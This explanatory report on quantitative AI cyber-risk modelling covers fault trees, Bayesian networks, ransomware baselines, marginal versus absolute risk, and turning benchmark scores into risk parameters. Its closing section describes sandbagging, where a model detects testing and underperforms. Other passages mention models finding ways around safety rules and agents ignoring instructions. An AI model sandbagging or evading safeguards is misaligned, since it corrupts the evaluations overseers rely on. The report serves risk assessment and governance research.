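A modeller can rewrite a fault tree as a Bayesian network in which the tables for the gates contain only zeros and ones. The modeller can then replace those values with probabilities in between, such as a 90% chance of harm when all the causes are present, but this requires specifying more numbers.

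### A risk threshold as a probability

The fullest proposal for using such networks in AI governance comes from Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The paper starts from the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published by 2025. Most were yes-or-no capability limits with undefined terms such as "meaningful" uplift. Many lacked a stated baseline for comparing the AI model, or didn't specify whether the attacker was a novice or an expert. A few included something measurable, such as the AI developer Magic's reference to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

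The white paper proposes breaking a threshold down into variables and connecting them in a network. Its example threshold covers AI models whose knowledge, tool use and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that defenders fall behind, or that cause a rapid or dramatic shift in threats. The analysis then narrows to social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information), and then to phishing.

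On the attackers' side, the candidate nodes cover realistic content, the targeting of victims, automated infrastructure and the volume of attacks. Jackson and colleagues gather evidence for each. In one experiment they cite, a fully automated AI system got 54% of recipients to click, as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. They also report a rise in recorded phishing attacks from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. The click rates support a node for the quality of emails, but the rise in attacks is much weaker evidence about AI because it could have many other causes.

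Defences have their own nodes in the model. In the illustrative phishing network, nodes for the AI model's command of language and for email filtering both influence whether an employee opens a malicious email. For each way in which AI helps attackers, the white paper looks for a countermeasure and a way to measure it, such as the accuracy of filters against AI-written emails, the effect of retraining staff, or the time needed to contain an attack. In the experiment with the 54% click rate, an AI model also detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. But a filter protects only the companies that install it, so the white paper also considers the cost of a defence and how likely companies are to apply it properly.

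The modeller turns the threshold into a probability by giving it its own node, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. The network might then return a 6% probability for "intolerable". An authority could decide in advance to require closer monitoring at 2% and a pause in deployment at 5%. The network can't supply those cut-offs, and Jackson and colleagues accept that society has to decide what is intolerable.

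A more basic difficulty is defining "intolerable" in terms of observable facts. Without a precise definition, a probability of 6% has no clear meaning. The sample threshold still contains words like "dramatic", and its creators admit it has some of the same faults as the thresholds they criticise.

The case study shows that one can break a vague threshold down into variables and find evidence for many of them, but not that the resulting network gives accurate estimates. An opened email is several steps away from a general failure of cyber defence, so a full network would need many more nodes. Jackson and colleagues conclude that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into the probabilities such a network requires, and they expect filling in the nodes to take the most work.

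They prefer Bayesian networks partly because these work with scarce data, whereas they think Monte Carlo simulation typically requires historical datasets. Touzet and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo simulation when data are scarce, using ranges that experts provide. Monte Carlo simulation is a method of calculation that can be run on a tree or a network, so it is not really an alternative to Bayesian networks. With either approach, experts have to supply the missing information.

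Standard Bayesian networks have two structural limits. First, they can't represent feedback loops. For example, better filters may push criminals towards phone calls, which may lead companies to spend less on filters, but the network's arrows can't form that loop. Second, a node's probability table grows exponentially with its number of parents. Each additional two-state parent doubles the number of rows, so a node with ten such parents needs 1,024 rows, more than most experts could sensibly estimate.

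Modellers can shrink the tables by adding intermediate nodes. If five of the parents feed into "quality of attack" and the other five into "strength of defence", two tables of 32 rows and one of four replace the original table of 1,024. This assumes that the parents affect the outcome only through those two summaries. If a particular attack technique defeats a particular defence, the smaller network will not capture that interaction.

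### Scenario chain or network

The scenario-based method, which models an attack as a chain of steps, is preferable to the threshold network when a provider wants an annual damage figure for a specific kind of attack, or wants to find the step at which a safeguard would help most. Experts can picture the attacker and the victim, and the result is in units that people can compare with real losses. Its weakness is that Murray and colleagues have to avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path, although real attackers often change course.

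A network is preferable when several pathways share causes, when defences interact with capabilities, or when the aim is to monitor how close the world is to a threshold. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, published on the forum LessWrong, points out that a network also shows which node or connection experts disagree about, whereas final risk figures alone hide the reasons for their differences.

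A risk model can combine a chain of steps with a Bayesian network. The white paper cites the cyber scenarios as an example of Bayesian networks in use, though with simplified success-or-failure nodes. Touzet and colleagues recommend building the scenario first, with event or fault trees, and then using a network to represent the dependencies. That order makes sense for a provider starting from nothing, because a chain is quicker to build and shows which steps need the additional structure.

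Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems* broadly agreed that the field should expect to use several risk models. Two models might produce very different damage figures but rank the same safeguard first, which may be all a provider needs to know. When their results differ, the team can look for the assumption responsible. Matching results are weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts and benchmark, since a shared mistake would bias both results in the same direction.

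### How much detail to include

Murray and colleagues give good reasons for adding steps to a risk model. Each step becomes easier to think about and can be matched to a narrow benchmark, and the results show where a safeguard would help. For example, an AI model that writes better malware but doesn't help attackers move through a network affects one step but not the next, and a single overall probability would hide this.

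But detail can make an estimate worse. Suppose experts know from past incidents that a state agency gets into a certain kind of network 90% of the time. The modeller splits this into two routes, and estimates a 50% chance of getting in through phishing and a 60% chance through software flaws. If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%. The missing ten points may come from bribed employees, compromised suppliers and other routes that the experts allowed for but didn't list. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different parts, so that the combined estimate doesn't match any attack they had in mind.

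Small errors accumulate too. If ten steps are each estimated to have a 90% chance, the overall chance is 35%, but if the true figure for each step is 85%, the overall chance is 20%. Random errors would partly cancel out, but experts who are too optimistic about one step are often too optimistic about the others. Adding parameters also increases the number of possible correlations, from ten pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten.

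Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step into smaller ones once an expert can estimate it and it captures the different ways AI could matter. They also leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. This seems the right default, and it favours coarser risk models than an engineer might like. Several workshop participants doubted that the available data justify more complexity. Modellers can test whether the extra detail is justified by building a simple version alongside the detailed one. If the detailed version gives a very different answer, they should be able to point to the evidence that explains the difference.

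### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Most current risk models describe one attack path against a fixed set of defences, but real attackers learn as they go. Touzet and colleagues use the example of phishing, where an attacker can use what they learned from 100 failed attempts in the next one. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success and nobody learns, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If the attacker's chance per attempt rises to 2% after the first 50, the overall chance is 78%. Defenders also learn, which could lower that figure.

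A time-indexed network can represent feedback without any arrow pointing back in time, by giving each variable a separate node for each period. For example, January's filters influence February's tactics, which influence March's filters. But ten variables over 12 months make 120 nodes, and someone has to estimate how each variable changes from month to month. Reusing the same probability tables every month saves work, but assumes that the variables keep affecting each other in the same way while AI capabilities improve.

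An agent-based model simulates attackers and defenders individually, with each following a set of rules. For example, a criminal group might switch to phone calls when fewer than 5% of its emails work, and a company might buy a better filter after two breaches. Running the simulation many times shows which patterns emerge, such as a wave of attacks before defences catch up. Modellers can use it to explore whether giving defenders early access to an AI model would help, but the results depend on behavioural rules that may be little more than guesses.

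The workshop paper considers a third option, keeping the risk model static and replacing it often. This is probably the best choice for an estimate covering the next few months, if the team gives the estimate an expiry date and has people to redo it. Workshop participants worried that the team won't have those people, because they thought risk modelling already had too few resources to keep up with changing risks. A dynamic risk model is worth the extra effort when the decision depends on how people will react, and not merely because the world changes.

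### Guarantees alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues looked at five other safety-critical industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that all of them combine probabilities with deterministic requirements. To test a deterministic requirement, engineers choose a limited set of severe events, make pessimistic assumptions and check whether the system passes or fails fixed criteria. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes further and excludes probabilistic estimates from certification because nobody can verify them.

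The water plant shows why both kinds of analysis are useful. No single failure is enough to shut it down, so it passes a single-failure test. Yet once an attacker is inside the office network, the chance of harm is 44%. At a second plant, a single event with a probability of 0.001 could cause a shutdown. This plant fails the test, although its risk is far below the first plant's 0.044. It also has no other safeguard to prevent a shutdown if the 0.001 estimate is far too low.

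Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of some AI harms must be zero, and that regulators should demand deterministic proof that these harms can't happen. They explain that nobody can provide such proof yet because developers can't list all the serious accidents in advance, AI models may find ways around safety rules, and some catastrophes can't be tested directly. They therefore call for urgent research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

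The case for combining the two approaches is strong, but "zero" is a stricter standard than the other industries achieve. The take-off rule guarantees that an aircraft can survive one specified failure under stated conditions, not that it will never crash. AI providers could adopt similarly limited requirements for the systems around an AI model. For example, they could assume that an AI agent ignores all its instructions and check whether its account permissions still keep it out of the payment system. Many other dangers would remain after a pass, but the result wouldn't depend on an estimate of how often the agent disobeys.

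### Structures by question

| Structure | Question it suits | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event chain | How much harm does this type of attack cause in a year? | Number of attempts, success probability for each step, damage per success | Omits other routes to the same harm |
| Event tree | What could follow from this event? | Probability of each branch, cost of each outcome | Forces partial successes and repeated attempts into yes or no |
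| Fault tree | Which combinations of causes would produce this harm? | A precisely defined harm, probability of each basic cause | Treats causes as independent when one AI model affects several |
| FAIR | How much might an organisation lose in a year? | Ranges for attempts, vulnerability and loss | Hides the mechanism and understates extreme or simultaneous losses |
| STPA | How could control fail even if every part works? | A map of controllers, actions and feedback | Produces a long list with no probabilities |
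| Bayesian network | How likely is it that a threshold has been crossed, given mixed evidence? | States, connections and a probability table for each node | Tables outgrow the evidence; feedback is missing |
| Time-indexed network | How does the risk change from month to month? | A Bayesian network and estimates of how each variable changes | Parameters multiply faster than data |
| Agent-based model | How will attackers and defenders react to each other? | Rules of behaviour for each group | Results reflect guesses about behaviour |

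## Estimating the risk without the AI model

Most quantitative risk models need two sets of numbers, one for a world without the AI model (the baseline) and one for a world with it. Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline first in all nine of their cyber scenarios. There are records of what attackers could do without AI, so experts can start from those and judge only what AI would change.

The baseline also limits how much AI can add. The deceptive emails already worked 95% of the time, so their success rate could not double, but an expert who didn't know the baseline might predict that it would.

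This order of work suits harms that people already cause by other means. An AI system escaping human control cannot happen without AI, so the baseline for that event is zero and the whole risk is uplift.

### A ransomware baseline in numbers

Murray and colleagues publish one baseline in detail, for ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers are groups of about ten people with resources of about $1 million. Each group is an "affiliate" of a larger criminal operation, which supplies the malware and takes a share of the ransom. The group breaks in through a known software flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, steals data and locks the files.

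| Parameter | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 (range 1 to 40) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) |
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Moving through the network | 65% |
| Locking the files | 80% |
| Victim pays | about 30% |
| Average ransom the group aims for | about $100,000 |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Multiplying the probabilities of the five technical steps gives an 11% chance of success, so the most likely values imply about 220 successful attacks a year. About 65 of them end in payment, for a total of $6.5 million in ransoms. Victims also bear recovery costs, even if they refuse to pay.

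**Number of groups.** LockBit, the most active ransomware operation of 2022, had about 190 affiliates at its height. From this, Murray and colleagues assume 150 affiliates for each of the three largest operations and 50 for each of five others, for a total of 700. They assume about 200 of these are ten-person groups. They also assume that 40% of these groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those attackers both lock and steal data, and that 29% of the groups doing both get in through a software flaw. The result is about nine groups, which they round to ten.

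The 29% comes from a survey by the security firm Sophos, but the share of ten-person groups is an assumption. The figure for locking and stealing data is also uncertain, because sources put the share of ransomware cases involving data theft between 30% and 96%. Using 90% instead of 40% would raise the number of groups from nine to 21. The team also estimates that about 80 ransomware operations exist but counts the affiliates of only eight. That omission may matter less than it seems, since the three largest operations account for 53% of attacks.

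**Attempts per group.** An attempt here means trying to exploit a flaw in a particular firm's system, and scanning the internet for targets doesn't count. No public source gives this number, so the team estimates it in three ways:

- **Working time:** an average attempt takes about five person-days. With six members working on attacks, the group could make six attempts a week. The team halves this to allow for poor coordination, which gives about 150 a year.
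- **Past successes:** each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year. If one attempt in ten succeeds, that means about 35 attempts per person and 350 per group.
- **Income:** a group that wants one ransom payment a month needs about 400 attempts a year.

The team settles on 200, giving most weight to the estimate from working time. The estimate from past successes depends heavily on what counts as one attacker. LockBit had roughly 2,500 victims over four years, or about three a year per affiliate, but an affiliate can be a whole group. If every affiliate had ten members, the same record would imply about 35 attempts per group instead of 350. American court cases fit the calculation better, because they attribute at least 12 attacks in two or three years to each of two individuals. But the people prosecutors pursue may be unusually active.

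The estimates from past successes and income both depend on the assumed success rate. If only 5% of attempts succeeded, the record of past successes would imply 700 attempts per group, but the number of successful attacks would stay the same. The data therefore constrain the product of attempts and success rate better than they constrain either one. That may be enough for a baseline, but uplift depends on the separate values, because AI could raise a 5% success rate by a factor of up to 20, compared with 10 for a 10% rate.

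**Chance of success at each step.** To calculate a success rate, a modeller needs to know how many attempts failed, and Murray and colleagues found little data on failures. They generally combine past rates with case studies, and one cybersecurity expert reviews each baseline in full. When the expert suggests a different value, the team usually accepts it. This review is a sensible way to catch gross errors, but one person's judgement can determine a parameter's value.

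**Harm per success.** Published ransom figures differ widely. Between January 2020 and May 2023, LockBit collected $91 million from about 1,700 attacks in the United States, or $53,000 per attack, including attacks where the victim paid nothing. If 30% of victims paid, their average payment was about $180,000. For firms with the revenue in this scenario, Sophos reports an average payment of $330,000 in 2024 but an average demand of $109,000. Victims are unlikely to pay three times what criminals ask, so probably the two averages cover different victims, or one is a mean and the other a median.

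One count of ransomware attacks that the team cites allows a rough check on the whole baseline. It gives about 2,500 attacks in the first quarter of 2025, or 10,000 a year at that rate. Applying the same fractions for firm size, double extortion and point of entry leaves about 460 a year by attackers of all kinds, so the figure of 220 for ten-person groups is at least the right order of magnitude.

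### Missing and incompatible records

Ransomware groups publish victims' names to pressure them, so a firm that pays quickly may never appear in a count of published names. Surveys, by contrast, overstate the number of attacks. Sophos found that about 57% of small and medium-sized firms had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year, while another survey found that only 46% had ever experienced one. There are about 360 million such firms worldwide, so the Sophos figure, taken literally, would mean over 200 million attacks a year, about 20,000 times the count of 10,000.

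Much of the gap must come from definitions and samples. A firm may report an attack that its filter blocked, and surveys probably reach few one-person businesses. The team had the same problem with a global figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be about 160,000 attempts for each of the 3,000 or so people they assume to be active, so they suspected that such statistics count every phishing email or scan. Many of these statistics also come from security companies, which sell more protection when the threat looks large.

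Under-reporting can distort estimates of total harm more than estimates of percentage uplift. If victims report one attack in four, true harm is four times the recorded figure, and a provider that compares the recorded figure with a fixed limit will badly underestimate the risk. The percentage uplift can still be right if the reporting rate stays the same. But if a new law makes victims report more attacks just as criminals adopt AI, a modeller could mistake better reporting for uplift.

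### The disappearing AI-free case

Murray and colleagues define the baseline as a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI that can't solve even the easiest task in the benchmarks they use. They rely mostly on data from the previous two or three years, before attackers widely adopted AI. As support, they note that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, in May 2024. But that is five tasks, so GPT-4o doesn't meet their definition. Some of the ransomware figures also date from early 2025. Counts of victims and ransoms don't show which tools the attackers used, so nobody can remove the attacks that involved AI from the data.

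If AI has already affected the data, the estimated uplift will be too small. Suppose that harm would be €80 million a year without AI, that recorded harm is €100 million because some attackers already use AI, and that full use would raise it to €120 million. A modeller who takes recorded harm as the baseline will report an uplift of 20%, when the true figure is 50%.

Using an earlier baseline reduces this problem but creates another, because crime changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and the average ransom its affiliates received fell to about $30,000 that year and $5,000 the next. The number of active ransomware groups rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. A modeller who uses 2022 as the baseline for 2026 would attribute all such changes to AI. Jackson and colleagues make a related criticism of existing cyber risk frameworks, which assume that attackers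 are human and that their characteristics stay fairly stable.

As AI use spreads, modellers will increasingly have to estimate what attackers would have done without it. Controlled trials can recreate an AI-free group, but only for the tasks in the trial. They can't show how many criminals would have been active in 2026 if nobody had released a capable AI model. The baseline will therefore depend more on judgement, even if incident reporting improves.

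### No AI, existing AI or the previous model

"Without the AI model" can also mean several things. Suppose a certain kind of attack would cause €15 million of expected harm a year without any AI, €45 million with the AI models already on the market, and €50 million if a new model were added to them. Suppose also that the expected harm would be €30 million a year if attackers had only the provider's previous model, and €50 million if they had only the new one.

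| Comparison case | Uplift | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | €35 million | How much harm has AI added in total? |
| AI already on the market | €5 million | How much harm would cancelling this release avoid? |
| Provider's previous model | €20 million | How much more dangerous has this provider's product become? |

All three figures are correct, but a provider that reports only one can make the same release look alarming or harmless.

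The term "marginal risk" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Murray and colleagues use it for the increase in risk over a world without AI, here €35 million. In debates about whether to release an AI model, it usually means the increase over what is already available, here €5 million. "Absolute risk" is the full €50 million.

### The case for marginal risk and the case against it

The argument for counting only the €5 million is that a provider can't prevent the rest. If it cancels the release, attackers will use the existing AI models and cause €45 million of harm anyway. Cancelling could even increase the harm if the new model would have drawn users away from a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. Marginal risk is the right quantity for a provider that wants to know the direct effect of its own decision.

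However, the argument depends on what "available" means. Nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work), but a company can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. If attackers can only occasionally get past the safeguards on a competitor's model, they don't have its full capabilities, and a comparison that assumes full access understates the uplift from the new release.

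Marginal risk also works badly as a rule when every company applies it. Suppose two companies offer equally capable AI models, and either model alone would raise harm from €15 million to €45 million. Withdrawing one model changes nothing while the other remains, so each company can truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero, even though the two models together have added €30 million of harm.

Small increases also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases adds 10% to the risk, the total after the tenth is

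$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times the starting level. Each release would pass a test that allowed increases of up to 10%, because each becomes part of the baseline for the next. Starting from €45 million, yearly harm would reach about €117 million without anyone having failed the test.

A fixed limit on absolute risk prevents this. With a limit of €60 million, the first three releases would pass, but the fourth would fail because it would bring the risk to about €66 million. The fourth provider could fairly complain that it had added no more than the others. A regulator might respond by requiring all providers to reduce their share of the risk, but it is difficult to divide the risk between them when their AI models are substitutes for each other.

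Neither approach is clearly easier to measure. Errors that affect both cases, such as under-reporting by a constant share, largely cancel out when the increase is expressed as a percentage. But if the estimates of €45 million and €50 million are each uncertain by €10 million for unrelated reasons, the €5 million difference is mostly noise. Estimating marginal risk also requires good information about competitors' AI models, which a provider may be unable to test thoroughly.

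On balance, absolute risk should determine whether the situation is acceptable, since the victims of an attack bear all of the harm. Marginal risk is more useful for deciding what a particular provider can do about it. Reporting both, along with the AI-free baseline, makes it much harder to hide a large total risk behind a small increase.

### The AI Office on marginal-risk clauses

Some providers' safety frameworks include a "marginal-risk clause", an exception based on the marginal argument. It covers cases in which a provider considers advancing its AI model's capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. The Signatory Taskforce discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026. The European Commission says the AI Office chairs this body, which helps signatories apply the Code consistently. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety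 and copyright obligations*, the AI Office stressed that providers should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, dates the AI Office's report on the meeting to 3 August and describes the conditions as stricter, with high requirements for evidence and procedure. It adds that the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's AI model is less safe. Without one, a provider could invoke the exception based on its own assessment of a competitor.

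The AI Office's position concerns when a provider may proceed because of its competitors. It doesn't stop a provider from calculating uplift over existing AI models or settle which baseline a risk estimate should use. But under this position, a provider takes a risk if it treats a small marginal increase as sufficient grounds for release, because providers in a competitive market could make that argument for almost every release, and the exception would then cover nearly all of them.

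## Turning evaluation results into parameters

After building the baseline, the modeller has to estimate how far an AI model would move each parameter. Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, but their results don't measure the parameters directly. In the ransomware baseline, attackers get into the network in 60% of attempts. On BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, the best AI agent that Murray and colleagues knew of had found 12.5% of them. These percentages measure different things, so replacing 60% with 12.5% would wrongly imply that AI makes criminals much worse at breaking in.

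The two figures are percentages of different things. The 60% is a percentage of attempts by experienced criminals who have already found a firm with a vulnerable web application and can pick the flaws that are easiest to exploit. The 12.5% is a percentage of a fixed list of flaws that an agent had to find by itself, and it would have been higher if the benchmark's creators had included more easy ones. Because of these differences, someone still has to judge what the benchmark score implies for an attacker's chances.

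### Key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that serves as indirect evidence about a parameter. To use one, the modeller chooses an evaluation close to the step in question, describes what a given score demonstrates, and asks experts to estimate the parameter for an AI model with that score. For a step in an attack, they estimate

$$P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

which is the chance that step $i$ succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded and that the attackers' AI model has the benchmark result $B$.

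The experts don't need to know which AI model got the score, so the mapping is reusable. When a new AI model comes out, evaluators run the benchmark and the modeller looks up the value for its score. The experts can also estimate values for scores that no AI model has reached yet, and an experiment on existing AI models can't provide those estimates.

Murray and colleagues considered 24 cyber benchmarks. They wanted benchmarks that were relevant to the attack steps, credible among researchers and still too hard for existing AI models. They also wanted fixed scoring rules, so that the same score would always mean the same ability, and tasks they could rank by difficulty. Most candidates failed because they used multiple-choice questions, which are unlike a real attack, or relied on a language model to grade the answers. The team chose Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench.

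They then assigned one benchmark to each parameter of the ransomware scenario. They used BountyBench to help estimate the chances of getting into the network, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights, and the number of groups and attempts. They used Cybench, which includes cryptography tasks, for the steps of moving through the network and locking the files, the chance that the victim pays, and the costs of ransom and recovery.

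Some of these links are weak. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark fits moving through a network or negotiating a ransom well. They use Cybench for the negotiation because the quality of the encryption might affect whether a victim pays. Participants in the team's expert workshop noted that the abilities of earlier AI models tended to rise together, so a model that coded well probably also negotiated well. They considered this less reliable for newer models, whose training can greatly improve technical skills without improving writing much.

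### One step, from score to probability

Getting into the network is one example of a step where this mapping was used. BountyBench has no reliable measure of task difficulty, so the team had language models rank 47 tasks in four ways and merged the rankings. A cybersecurity expert checked the order for some of the tasks.

Next, the team converted the best agent's results into a single level of ability. The agent had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest, for a total of 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks (1 + 2 + … + 14) add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. Task 14 involves a flaw in the machine-learning library Paddle that lets an attacker write files where they shouldn't be able to.

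The estimators then judged how often attackers would get into the network with an AI model that could solve task 14 and all easier tasks. They did the same for a model that could solve every task.

| Attackers' AI model | Most likely chance of getting in | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None, or no real help (baseline) | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Solves tasks 1 to 14 | 66% | 18% to 93% |
| Solves every task | 77% | 25% to 92% |

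Language models acting as cybersecurity experts supplied the last two rows. The human experts who discussed this step expected a sharper jump. They thought the easier tasks would give attackers hardly any help, while the harder ones could bring the success rate close to 100% because they involve exploiting flaws that by definition can give access. If they are right, the kind of task an AI model can solve matters more than the percentage it solves.

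Converting the results to a single level loses much of this information. The agent had solved only two of the 14 tasks the team credited it with, and it had also solved three much harder ones. An agent that solved only tasks 20, 46 and 47 would also score 113 and receive the same value, although it could do the two hardest tasks in the benchmark. In the published results, a task also counted as solved if the agent completed it in any of three tries, which overstates how consistently it succeeds.

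The human experts estimated uplift at only five BountyBench tasks, so the team needed the hardest of those five that was no harder than task 14. It chose a LibreChat task, but its paper ranks that task 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, the task was too hard and the rule should have selected task 3. The human estimates for the best AI of the time would then describe a more capable agent than the rule allows.

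The team had no task-by-task Cybench results for the best AI model. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of 37 tasks, or about 20. The team assumed that the model would have failed the five tasks Anthropic didn't run, which gave 20 out of 42. The team then ranked the tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, and the 20th took 45 minutes. The nearest easier task for which the language models had given estimates took 43 minutes, but the nearest for which human experts had given estimates took only 11. The human experts' estimates therefore describe a noticeably weaker AI model than the one Anthropic tested.

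The method is a reasonable way to make expert judgement explicit, but the numbers it produced for this step are not precise enough to guide a release decision. The most likely value rises by six percentage points, within a range of 18% to 93%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### When a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when AI models solve practically all of it, as has now happened with Cybench. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the AI model solved every Cybench task it was tested on, and that the benchmark was no longer informative about the most capable AI models. For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues had to rely on a public leaderboard that lacked results for newer AI models, so their 12.5% was probably already too low in October 2025. A provider that wanted to use the mapping today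 would have to run the benchmark itself.

Above saturation, the mapping gives every AI model the same value. If a provider's old and new AI models both solve every task, the new one's estimated uplift over the old one is zero, however much better it is at attacking real networks. The value at saturation describes an AI model that can only just solve the hardest task, so for a stronger AI model it is closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

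A saturated benchmark may also have been a poor indicator from the start. The estimated success rate for moving through the network, which depends on Cybench, rises from 70% at the October 2025 level to only 71% at saturation. Better AI may add little at that step, but Murray and colleagues point out that low uplift across a benchmark's whole range can also mean that the benchmark measures the wrong thing or covers too narrow a range of difficulty.

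When a benchmark becomes too easy for AI models, the modeller needs to find a harder indicator and ask the experts again, this time to map the new indicator's results to parameter values. It is best to do this before the old benchmark is fully saturated, because the modeller can then test the same AI models on both and check that the two mappings give similar values.

### What each kind of evidence can inform

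A benchmark is only one kind of indicator, and different parameters call for different evidence.

| Evidence | What it can inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether the AI model has the knowledge a step requires | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Task benchmarks | Whether an AI agent can carry out a technical step, and how hard a version of it | Defenders, choice of target, the links between steps |
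| Simulated networks | How often an agent gets through many steps in a row, and where it gets stuck | Alert defenders, number of attackers, damage |
| Red-teaming | Whether a dangerous behaviour or a way past the safeguards exists, and how much effort it takes to find | How often it would happen in real use |
| Human uplift trials | How much the AI model changes people's success rate | Other people, other tasks and later AI models |

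A test on a simulated network resembles a whole attack more closely than a benchmark does, because the agent has to use what it gains at one step to carry out the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts, and had completed 22 steps on average. For a risk model, the step at which each attempt failed is at least as useful as the overall success rate, because it shows which parameters still limit attackers' chance of success.

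Three successes in ten attempts should not go straight into a risk model as a 30% success rate. With so few attempts, the true rate in the same simulated network could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. That network also had no active defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Without such a penalty, an attacker with a 30% chance per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In a defended network, the first failure might alert the staff and make the next attempt harder.

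Human uplift trials come closest to measuring the quantity a risk model needs. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either language models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of participants with AI achieved, compared with 6.6% of those without.

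These results don't rule out that AI helped. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, and a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group. AI could therefore have almost doubled the success rate. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If novices without AI would succeed at a task 30% of the time, this implies 42% with AI, with a plausible range of 22% to 79%.

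That interval is still more useful to a modeller than the statement that the main result was not statistically significant. The modeller can use it as a range in the risk model, and it excludes very large effects on a typical task, such as a fivefold increase. But it applies to novices using AI models from mid-2025. Later models may help more, and trained biologists may benefit differently.

Trials like this are slow and expensive, and some are impossible. Murray and colleagues note that nobody can recruit a leading state's hackers for a realistic trial of espionage. These limits justify using benchmarks for some parameters, but not preferring them where a trial is feasible. A sensible compromise is to run trials on a few important steps and use the results to check the values that experts inferred from benchmarks.

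### Updating on a test result

Jackson and colleagues describe Bayesian updating as a way to refine risk estimates when new results arrive from benchmarks, red-teaming or incidents. Updating on a test result requires three inputs: the probability, estimated before the test, that the AI model has the capability; how often AI models with the capability pass; and how often those without it pass.

Suppose that the prior probability of the capability is 0.2, and that the AI model passes with probability 0.9 if it has the capability and 0.15 if it doesn't. After a pass, the probability is

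$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.15} = 0.60$$

and after a failure it is

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.85} \approx 0.03$$

Suppose 20% of AI models have a certain capability, and a test for it passes 90% of the models that have it and 15% of those that don't. A model that passes still has a 40% chance of lacking the capability, because most models lack it.

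The modeller can then turn this probability into a parameter. In the first ransomware example, better emails raised the chance of a foothold from 20% to 30%. If the capability is writing those emails, the expected chance of a foothold is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26% after a pass, and just over 20% after a failure.

The pass rates are the hardest inputs to obtain. Ideally, evaluators would run the same test on several AI models whose capability they had already established by better means, such as an uplift trial. Few such AI models exist, so the rates will usually be judgements too, and the modeller should try several values.

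If a second test were independent of the first and had the same pass rates, a second pass would raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.90. The probability should rise by less if both tests use similar tasks, because whatever let an incapable AI model pass the first may also let it pass the second.

### Why a result can mislead

**Poor elicitation.** Elicitation means getting an AI model to show its full ability, for instance by giving it better tools, instructions or more computing time. Suppose testers do this badly, so that a capable AI model fails the test 40% of the time instead of 10%. After a failure, the probability that the AI model is capable is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.68), or about 0.11, nearly four times as high as before. Criminals who put more work into the same AI model may find the capability that the testers missed.

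**Evaluation awareness.** An AI model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In the worst case, a capable model passes only as often as an incapable one, here 15% of the time, so the result provides no information and the probability that the model is capable stays at 20%. Repeating the test doesn't help, but a modeller who treated two failures as ordinary, independent evidence would wrongly lower that probability to about 0.3%.

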